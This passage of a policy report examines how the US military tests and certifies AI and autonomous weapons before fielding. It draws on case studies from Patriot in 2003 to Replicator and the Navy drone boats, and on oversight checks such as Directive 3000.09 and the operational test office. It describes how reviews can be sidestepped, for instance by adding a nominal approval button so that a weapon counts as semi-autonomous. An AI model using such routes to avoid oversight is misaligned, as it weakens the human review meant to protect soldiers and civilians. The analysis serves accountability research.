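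A system may also be immature even when each of its parts is mature. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, three AI agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound, but the agents assume different positions for the same forces, so the combined plan does not work. Hardware parts can also fail to work together, but engineers normally define the connections between them in advance, whereas agents generate the messages they exchange as they work.

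Technology readiness levels are still useful for a drone's airframe, battery and radio. For its autonomous functions, the Department of Defense suggests certifying a system task by task, much as a human operator qualifies for particular jobs, and adding tasks as the system improves. Richard and colleagues would also set conditions under which the evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Such a certificate would give a commander more information than a readiness level of 9. For example, it might state that version 5.2, with trained operators, recognises tanks in open desert by day with an error rate below 2 per cent, and that this holds until the next update.

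### Who has what an independent tester needs?

An independent tester needs access to resources held by both the supplier and the government. The supplier has the training data, the model and the records of its own tests, including any demonstrations it chose not to show, while the government has the test ranges, the soldiers and the classified intelligence about enemy equipment. A tester with only the finished product can count its errors but may not find out what causes them. With the training data, the tester could see which terrain or weather is missing and concentrate on testing the system in those conditions.

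The Department of Defense tells its testers to expect some suppliers to call important data proprietary and refuse to share it. The contract largely determines whether the government can insist on getting it. CNAS recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure, because testers may otherwise not know that the AI is there.

Even with full access, a government needs people who can use that access. Goussac and Boulanin argue that buyers must be able to test suppliers' claims independently, but report that many armed forces are short of skilled staff. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, told the Air Force in 2023 that it could not successfully build AI into its systems without much better testing. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose frontier models could run on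 its most highly classified networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not make a matching increase in its ability to evaluate them.

Common standards would save some of this work, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says that proper testing usually takes much longer than the timescales of the Pentagon's four contracts for general-purpose models.

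Programme managers may also put off the hardest tests if they expect a bad result to cost the programme money. GAO's *Best Practices* reported in 2000 that Pentagon test results were often tied directly to funding decisions, which set programme managers against testers.

The supplier's advantage has limits, though. Frontier model developers cannot read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, so they too have to watch how it behaves and may miss faults. Richard and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their own evaluation programmes in July 2026. Even if a supplier were forced to share everything it knows, the buyer might still not learn how often the system fails.

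### Learning from early use

If no affordable test can show whether a system is ready, careful early use may supply some of the missing evidence. The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible for autonomous systems and that many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continued testing and monitoring after fielding. Richard and colleagues go further and treat fielding an AI agent as a decision that officials have to keep making for as long as it is in service.

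Early use has an advantage over a test range because the soldiers, weather and enemy are real. It can also start small. Suppose 59 trials without a failure have ruled out a failure rate above 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A commander then allows 20 uses, few enough that a 5 per cent failure rate would cause no more than one failure on average. If all 20 succeed, the 79 successes rule out a rate above 3.7 per cent, so the same rule permits another 26 uses. After six such rounds without a failure, the total passes 299, enough to rule out a rate above 1 per cent. Salako and Muhammad describe a more rigorous version for self-driving cars, which limits the risk at first and relaxes the limits as safe operation continues.

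Armed forces can test a system by using it in real operations only if they can tolerate its failures. They could reasonably test a drone that sometimes gets lost on a supply run this way, but not one that sometimes attacks friendly vehicles. For dangerous tasks, the software can make recommendations that nobody acts on, and testers can compare them with what the operators decided. This is much safer, but it won't show how an enemy would respond to the system.

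The records must also separate false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that a log which counts both simply as failures can make a system look much safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An air-defence system that fires at a bird wastes a missile, but missing an attack drone may kill a crew. The armed forces also need to keep the records and combine them. An older National Academies study of operational testing found no process for archiving test data and no standard way of reporting it.

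Sometimes nobody can tell whether an AI system made the right decision. If a self-driving car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would otherwise have happened to judge whether it needed to brake. If a targeting system recommends a strike on a building, the strike may destroy the evidence of who was inside. Early use is therefore a good way to learn how well a system navigates or intercepts drones, but a much poorer way to learn whether it picks lawful targets.

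Someone also needs the authority to stop a trial. The commander and the testers should agree beforehand which results will end it, for example two misidentified friendly vehicles in a month. After several months the trial may be harder to stop, because the unit may depend on the system and its managers may have reported it as a success. The person who applies the rule should not have a bonus that depends on delivery. Monitoring also needs continuing money and staff, and a programme that skipped tests because it lacked them will probably struggle to monitor the system properly in the field.

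## What does the record show about immature systems?

An immature system may fail in a trial, arrive late, or reach military units before it is ready. Its makers often learn what to fix from a failed trial. The public record contains many failed trials and late deliveries, but far fewer clear cases of premature deployment.

### Late arrivals on the fast route

In its July 2026 assessment, GAO found that 18 of 40 middle tier programmes had started with immature technologies. It also looked at eight programmes that remained on the pathway, and seven of them still had immature technologies. GAO normally calls a technology immature at readiness level 6 or below.

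GAO ties these figures mainly to late delivery, not to early fielding. The project to replace the B-52 bomber's engines began on the pathway, moved to the standard route and will take 14 years to provide an initial capability. The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, so it would probably have been quick on any route.

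Loose rules explain part of the problem. Pentagon policy reserves the pathway for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years, but sets no minimum readiness level. Eleven programmes joined without identifying their critical technologies. The XM30 infantry fighting vehicle programme did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after joining, and the Army rated several of them immature. GAO also found that programmes used a pathway meant for speed to mature technologies because they had no other good way to do so. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

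GAO's sample consists of 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive unclassified weapons programmes, mainly ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites. A cheap drone or a yearly subscription to a language model would rarely cost enough to qualify, so the figures are only indirect evidence about AI.

A programme that runs late can still field a system before it is fully tested. GAO found eight major programmes on the standard route that had postponed steps such as operational testing without changing the official date for first use. If a programme planned twelve months of testing before that date and starts six months late, it can either halve the testing or miss the date. GAO expects such programmes to miss their dates, but a manager whose bonus depends on punctuality has a reason to shorten the tests instead. The independent test office may struggle to stop this, given the GAO warning in Defense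 News that faster fielding could outpace the office.

### The Sergeant York gun

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted an armoured anti-aircraft gun that could keep up with its new tanks and protect them from Soviet planes and helicopters. To save time, it asked for proven parts. Ford Aerospace won the contract in 1981 with a design that combined an existing tank chassis and Swedish-designed guns with a radar derived from the F-16 fighter's. A computer would pick out aircraft, rank them by threat and aim the guns. The Army named the weapon the Sergeant York and planned to buy 618.

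The parts had worked elsewhere but did not work well together, so an auditor checking them one at a time would have found little wrong. The radar had trouble picking out low-flying helicopters against trees and other ground clutter. Soviet helicopters were also acquiring missiles that could hit a tank from beyond the gun's range of about four kilometres. The Army nevertheless began ordering production guns in 1982, before finishing realistic operational tests, and continued to defend the weapon as criticism grew.

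Those tests took place in 1985. That August, Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, cancelled the programme, on which the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion. He concluded that the gun did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify paying for the rest.

The Army never sent the Sergeant York gun to war, so this was a failed trial, not a premature deployment. But the early orders could have led to a premature deployment, because each gun the Army bought gave it more to lose from a bad result. A secretary less willing to admit a loss might have sent the finished guns to Europe anyway.

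### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot air-defence system had been in service for nearly two decades when American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. It could classify and engage targets automatically. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar.

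A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably also failed. The Patriot crew lacked its normal communications, had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to trust the system.

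The Army had seen some of these problems before. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the equipment for telling friend from foe had already performed badly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

The risk of false alarms was greater because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real attacks. Testers would have needed roughly 30,000 trials without a mistake to rule out that error rate.

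A fully informed principal would still have sent Patriot to Kuwait, because it protected troops from missiles, but would probably have demanded more human checking before a battery fired at anything that might be an aircraft. Patriot was ready to stop ballistic missiles but not to operate largely automatically among many friendly aircraft, so using it that way in 2003 was arguably premature.

The Army had seen the identification problem in its own exercises, so a more candid supplier would have told it little that was new. The failure to act seems to have come less from hidden information than from weak responsibility inside the government, perhaps because the fault also concerned the Air Force, the Navy and allied forces.

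### Replicator's thousands of drones

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and forces. She promised that the military would field thousands of autonomous drones, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere, within 18 to 24 months. The drones would be "attritable", or cheap enough for commanders to accept losing some.

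Hicks had not yet chosen the drones when she gave the speech. She and her former speechwriter, Sherman, write in *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history, that her team had kept the plan from most of the Pentagon so that nobody could dilute or delay it. After a public promise, there would be "no going back". This was a sensible way for a principal to overcome resistance from her agents, but it also committed them to a number and a date before anyone knew which systems could meet those targets.

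Hicks's team first reviewed drones already in the budget and judged that industry could build enough "ready-enough" systems in time. Officials then chose the first group by December 2023, completing in a few months what normally takes one to two years, partly by holding reviews at the same time instead of one after another. Hicks said this was different from building a weapon before finishing its design.

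In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected Replicator to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough to deploy. The public still knows little about how officials made those decisions.

The military had apparently received hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until a few months earlier, said his team had delivered hundreds and put thousands more on contract (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). DefenseScoop (2025) reported the same estimate from several current and former officials. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for legislators, attributes it to one former official, who may be Allen. Hicks and Sherman say the project was on track when they left office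 in January 2025, but they do not know whether it met the target.

The Pentagon has published no count, so the estimate of hundreds rests on what officials remember. Officials still in office sounded more optimistic. In June 2025 Hegseth told Congress that Replicator had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands of systems, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Accounts of what went wrong also differ. The Defense Post's *Pentagon’s Plan to Field AI-Powered Drones on the Battlefield Hits Snags* reports that people involved told the Wall Street Journal about technical flaws, high costs and bureaucracy, and that some blamed the military for pushing systems that were not ready. The Pentagon reportedly also struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different manufacturers. Hicks and Sherman give more weight to the role of Congress, which passed the 2024 budget six months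 late and then passed no regular defence budget for 2025.

On the available evidence, Replicator delivered its drones late. A target that counts drones rewards officials for accepting them, whether or not they work well. If officials had accepted drones regardless of quality, they would probably have come closer to the target. Either they turned some drones away or the factories could not build enough, and in both cases the deadline did not lead officials to send the forces thousands of unready weapons.

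Replicator may have brought in some immature systems. MeriTalk quotes an official who said that the hundreds of delivered drones were "not just for exercises". The Congressional Research Service lists range and bad weather as open questions about how well the drones would suit the Pacific. In September 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general finished evaluating whether the first group met the needs of the American command there. The whole report is classified, and the DoD Office of Inspector General's page for it, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025), offers no redacted version. Members of Congress can read classified reports, but some have complained that information about Replicator was hard to get.

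Hicks and Sherman compare their project, Replicator, with the rush to supply MRAP trucks in Iraq. Casualties among Americans travelling in MRAPs were about 75 per cent lower than among those in Humvees, the lighter vehicles that MRAPs replaced. But Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the MRAP programme used only proven technology and had an almost unlimited budget. Replicator had about $1 billion over two years and depended on software that was still in development.

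After the deadline, the Pentagon moved Replicator to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, as it told The Washington Times (2025). WJBC reported that the group had less than two years to deliver. The later request of about $54 billion for the group suggests that Replicator's apparent shortfall did not make its new managers less ambitious. A much larger budget could be justified if the first drones proved useful, but the evidence for that is secret too.

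### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's trials of autonomous boats in 2025 went wrong more publicly. In April the office buying the boats publicised a successful software demonstration, according to a repost of a Reuters article titled *US Navy's Drone Program Could Use Ukrainian Help*. In May the Navy tried to launch about 30 boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. More than a dozen stopped accepting commands and drifted in the path of other vessels, and military crews worked through the night to tow them in.

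The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) is the source for details of the May trial. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to Anduril, quotes it at length. Four sailors wrote in a routine follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and warned of safety violations and possible deaths. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

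In a separate test, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention, according to the Reuters report in Dawn. A post titled *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* quotes an account of what appears to be the same accident. According to that account, an operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. L3Harris, a software supplier, replied that the operator did not work for it and that its software had proved able to control equipment from different manufacturers. The boats later received a physical button to prevent this from happening again.

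Weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled off California during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best models. While officials tried to fix its software, another drone boat ran into its side, jumped over it and landed in the water, Jeans reported for Reuters. Rival manufacturers Saronic and BlackSea had each built one of the boats. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error as well as software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon paused an autonomy software contract with L3Harris, according to Reuters.

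These were failed trials, and the purpose of a trial is to find failures. Anduril similarly argued that its setbacks were typical of weapons development and did not indicate underlying flaws in its technology, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The setbacks also included engine damage to an uncrewed jet and a 22-acre fire after a test of a counter-drone system.

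Anduril is right that a company whose systems never fail in testing is probably testing them too gently. A boat that stalls off California does far less harm than one that stalls in the Taiwan Strait. But the sailors' complaint was partly about what the company had told them. If a supplier's staff give the buyer wrong information about a system, the buyer may run a more dangerous trial than it intended and learn less from it. The short quotations from the sailors' report do not show whether the staff knew their information was wrong.

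The trials also show how slowly bad news can reach the public. The Independent reported that Congress approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels in July 2025. The Journal's article on the May failure did not appear until November. Some legislators may have heard about the failure privately, but voters could not have known.

### A drone that soldiers stopped using

Anduril's Altius drones, which circle before attacking a target, are a more serious case because soldiers used them in combat. According to the TechCrunch summary, front-line troops from Ukraine's security service reported that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and the troops stopped using them in 2024. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on the performance of Anduril's equipment. The Pentagon also chose a drone from the Altius family for Replicator. It is unclear whether Pentagon officials knew about the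 Ukrainian complaints.

This deployment may have been premature, but a fully informed Ukrainian commander could reasonably have tried the drones anyway. Ukraine was short of weapons, and a drone that crashes before reaching the enemy wastes money but usually doesn't harm its own side. The soldiers could also stop using the drones if they performed badly. Continuing to buy them after reports of poor performance would be harder to defend than trying them.

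### The Army's command network

In July 2025 the US Army gave a team led by Anduril a contract worth about $100 million for a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system. The team included Palantir and Microsoft. The system was meant to let commanders share data and plan attacks much faster than the Army's older software allowed. The 4th Infantry Division began trying it in exercises.

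On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, described the prototype in an internal memo as a very high security risk. The Army could not control which users saw which data, see what they were doing or verify that the software was secure, and an enemy who got into the network might have gone unnoticed. Some applications from outside companies had not gone through the Army's security checks, and one had 25 serious flaws in its code.

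After the memo leaked in October, the Army said its security process had worked and that it was dealing with the problems. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. All three replies may be true, because an early prototype can have serious flaws that engineers fix within weeks, and the memo covered software from several companies.

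The network belongs with the failed trials because Chiulli found the faults while the Army was still developing a prototype, and the Army has not reported any harm. The case would be very different if the division had gone to war with that version in September. The memo is unusually direct evidence of hidden information, since a senior official on the buyer's side wrote that the Army could not check what its suppliers had built. Ordinary field exercises might not have revealed the faults, because a network can work normally for its users while an intruder reads everything on it.

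### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Press reports indicate that American forces used the Maven Smart System, with Claude running inside it. On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12.

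Many people have linked the two facts, but the public evidence does not establish a connection.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| American forces used AI-assisted targeting in the campaign | Press reports |
| American forces hit the school | US military investigators called this likely |
| An AI system identified the school as a target | Not established |
| An error by an AI system contributed to the deaths | Not established |
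| AI played no part in the strike | Not established |

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on 12 March to ask whether anyone had used Maven or other AI to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not released its investigation when Military Times reported on a later congressional hearing.

The mistake may have come from outdated targeting information. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. An analyst with an outdated map could have made the mistake without any AI, and a model using the same information could have repeated it faster. But AI might also have prevented it, because software can compare old and new images and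 detect changes, as Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the hearing.

The strike on the school is not yet evidence of premature deployment. Investigators would first have to find that an AI system contributed to the decision, then determine whether more testing would have revealed the fault and whether analysts without the system would have made fewer mistakes over the whole campaign. Feldstein questioned how much the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, even the Pentagon may be unable to compare the system's mistakes with those analysts would have made without it.

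The Pentagon must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but the law does not require it to say whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and funding for its data system, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. An official who fields a targeting system too early has little reason to fear blame if nobody records what the system did.

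### What the cases have in common

| Case | Outcome | Pressure or incentive on record |
|---|---|---|
| Middle tier programmes | Late delivery | Vague entry rules and no better way to mature technology |
| Sergeant York | Failed trial | Production orders before testing was complete |
| Patriot, 2003 | Premature deployment in one role, arguably | Nobody took responsibility for fixing a known fault |
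| Replicator | Late delivery | A public deadline and a target that counted drones |
| Drone boats | Failed trials | Political demand for drones and possibly misleading advice from a supplier |
| Altius in Ukraine | Possible premature deployment | Urgent need in wartime |
| Army command network | Failed trial | Suppliers' software that the buyer could not verify |
| School strike in Minab | Unknown | No duty to record the part AI played |

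These documents contain ample evidence of pressure for speed. Hicks and Sherman openly describe using a public deadline to make the Pentagon move faster. There is much less evidence of corrupt or self-interested motives. No document shows a manager skipping a test to win a promotion, and only the sailors' report comes close to accusing a supplier of misleading the buyer. However, official papers rarely mention career motives, so their absence from these documents proves little.

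The cases are also weak evidence of how often each outcome occurs. Outsiders learned about the drone boats from leaked videos and about the Army network from a leaked memo. A targeting model that makes mistakes on a classified network leaves no video and may leave no witnesses who know that AI was involved. Premature deployment of AI could therefore be rare, or common but mostly hidden from outsiders. The failed trials show that testers and users sometimes catch serious faults before fielding, at least when somebody with no stake in the programme is watching.

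## Which checks stand before fielding, and how well do they work?

Military lawyers review an American weapon before the armed forces use it. If the weapon can choose its own targets, senior officials may also have to approve it. If it is expensive enough, the law requires operational testing before full-rate production. Congress controls funding throughout the process. Some of these checks can stop a system, but others only produce advice that officials in a hurry can ignore.

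### Legal review

Pentagon policy has required military lawyers to review new weapons since 1974. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to conduct similar reviews, but the United States has not ratified it.

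If the lawyers reviewing a weapon find it unlawful, the programme has to change it or give it up. But they judge a weapon in its intended use, and most weapons are lawful in some use. Suppose a drone's software mistakes one tractor in 50 for a tank. The drone is probably lawful in an empty desert, but a commander may later want to use it near farms. The lawyers also rely on the programme's test results, so their opinion on the drone's accuracy can be no more reliable than those tests. Software that only recommends targets may not count as a weapon, in which case a programme might never ask for a review.

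Hegseth shortened the process for counter-drone weapons in a memo of 28 September 2026. Lawyers should now generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth seems to have reissued the memo in November, when *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported the correction.

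Ten days gives a lawyer time to read a file but not to order new trials. If she finds the evidence thin, she can delay the start of the ten days by saying she lacks the information she needs, but she will have to defend that to people who want the weapon. It also matters a lot who decides whether a change is material, because a software update can look minor to a manager and still change which objects the system fires at.

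Under the memo, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an official doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must tell the secretary's office. Neither the announcement nor ExecutiveGov's summary mentions a similar duty to explain an approval, so an official who is unsure has a new reason to approve.

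For counter-drone weapons that may be the right incentive, because drones are killing soldiers now and an imperfect defence is often better than none. Under the memo's safeguards, officials can grant interim approvals only when testing points to low or manageable risk, and a delivery counts as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely. The same rules would be harder to defend for a weapon that attacks people, where a mistaken approval could do far more harm than a few weeks' delay.

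### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development starts. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

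These officials must confirm that testing has been realistic and that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires operators to use such weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war, and it requires clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off.

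Unlike most of these checks, the review can stop a weapon before the Pentagon has spent much on it. It can also stop a finished weapon, but it applies to fewer systems than people tend to assume.

| System | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes |
| A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while the crew supervises | No, because of an exemption for local defence |
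| A missile that homes in on a target chosen by an operator | No, because it is only semi-autonomous |
| A jammer that automatically disables enemy drones' radios | No, because it uses no lethal or physical force |
| Software that recommends targets for a person to approve | No |

A supplier could avoid the senior review by adding a button that an operator must press to approve each target. The drone would then count as semi-autonomous, even if the operator had five seconds to decide and nearly always agreed. Testers would have to watch operators at work to find out whether the button is a real safeguard or a formality. The software that has attracted the most concern, such as the Maven Smart System with a language model, also needs no senior review as long as a person makes the final choice.

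The exemption for local defence makes sense because a missile may arrive in seconds and the crew has a strong interest in the gun working. But Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is the same general kind of system. Because the exemption is based on a weapon's purpose, it applies no matter how many friendly aircraft are nearby.

A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. If the supplier retrains the model every month, someone has to decide each month whether the difference is substantial, and the programme office will usually know the most about the changes.

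The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) explains that section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees, with the weapon concerned, the reason and the expected duration. The act does not limit the number of waivers, or require the Pentagon to report weapons that were not reviewed because the programme classed them as semi-autonomous. Classing a weapon this way is probably easier than getting a waiver.

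### An overdue update

In May 2026, Emil Michael told senators that the policy on autonomous weapons needed updating, but he gave no date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June, ordered the defence secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive by the start of December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon did something similar in April 2026, when it approved but did not publish a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official guide to how American forces choose what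 to attack.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

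Both can be true, because the chapter describes what may come and the official described current practice. But if the forces move in that direction, more of their weapons will meet the directive's definition of autonomous and need senior review. The update could give the reviewers more staff and a deadline. It could also narrow the definition or add exemptions to keep the number of reviews small.

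The memorandum gives some support to both possibilities. It directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to ensure that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. In a letter about the directive that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon what protects civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked how it balances rapid adoption against the risk that enemies might trick an autonomous weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops. A supplier's trials would probably not answer the second question, because they seldom include an opponent trying to make the weapon hit the wrong people.

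### Operational testing

Congress set up the operational test office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director reports to the defence secretary and sends findings to Congress, which gives legislators a source of information outside the programme.

Under US law, a major defence acquisition programme, the most expensive kind, may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Pentagon's operational test office must approve the test plan. It then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

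The law requires the test and the report, but the defence secretary can still order full production of a weapon that performed badly. Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York gun after its tests in 1985, but he could have continued the programme. The testing office's real power is to make sure that the secretary and Congress both know about the poor results if production goes ahead.

A programme can also put many weapons into service before it needs the report, because the law limits full-rate production but not use. In the extreme case, the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft to the United States and its allies and American pilots had flown some of them in combat.

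Most military AI never goes through this check. A language-model contract worth $200 million is well below the cost threshold, and so are many small drones. Software upgrades often belong to a larger programme that finished its operational tests years ago. The office can choose to oversee other programmes, including middle tier ones, and has long done so, but it needs enough staff to do the work.

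### The test office since May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to immediately eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its staff. GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) examined the results. The office's authorised civilian posts fell by two-thirds within about a month and then partly recovered.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
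|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The recovery was uneven. Cyber assessment regained almost all its posts, while land warfare still had only about a quarter of them.

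The office also shortened its list of programmes to oversee, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. GAO found several reasons for the reduction, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Programmes normally leave the list when they finish testing, but the list had held steady or grown in the three previous years.

The office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six at the lowest point. With 45 posts and 173 programmes, it would have about four. These ratios are a rough measure of workload and do not reflect the loss of expertise. The action officers, who each follow a set of programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both.

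A stoppage on a support contract interrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder to oversee programmes that involve classified information. This matters for AI because many of the hardest questions about targeting software are classified.

The action officers said the cuts had increased the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning weaknesses that nobody has recorded. GAO reported this risk but did not identify a weapon that had failed in the field because of the cuts. Employees who have just lost most of their colleagues may also exaggerate the damage. But a fault that nobody recorded would be unlikely to appear in an audit a year later, so the lack of a confirmed failure is only mildly reassuring.

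The Pentagon's case for the cuts is stronger than its critics sometimes acknowledge. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own operational test organisation, and officials in Washington can duplicate its work. An office that is blamed for missing a fault but never for delaying a weapon has reason to demand too much testing. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

But the service testers are a weaker substitute than this argument assumes, because they belong to the service that wants the weapon. Much of the work that matters for AI is also not strictly required by law. The statute was written with ships, aircraft and tanks in mind, and a reviewer who does only what is required could ignore most autonomous software. Action officers worried that the services might use the middle tier pathway to avoid certain tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly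 requiring the office to oversee middle tier and classified programmes.

The pressure on the office has continued. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Organisations that promote autonomous weapons are also gaining testing roles. Under Project Agincourt, Hegseth's plan to create the Autonomous Warfare Command, one joint task force is to handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The task force's testers would answer to a commander whose job is to deploy the systems.

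### Does independent testing slow programmes down?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 review of test policies, traces delays blamed on testing to unrealistic plans. These plans include optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests, and the tests show that the assumptions were wrong. Programmes still frequently cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay, and the case for less oversight rests partly on the claim that testing makes weapons late.

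Suppose a manager promises a drone in 60 months and leaves two months for repairs after operational testing. The testers find eight faults that take a month each to fix, so the drone arrives six months late, and the programme records testing as the cause of the delay. Without the test, the drone would have arrived on time but with all eight faults.

Testing can still waste time if it happens too late. If the testers had tried an early prototype, engineers might have fixed six of the faults while the design was easy to change, leaving two for the end, and the drone would have met its date. GAO recommends that programmes bring in testers when they first plan a purchase, test in repeated cycles and collect users' opinions throughout. It also recommends giving testers the supplier's digital twin, a virtual copy of the system for simulated trials.

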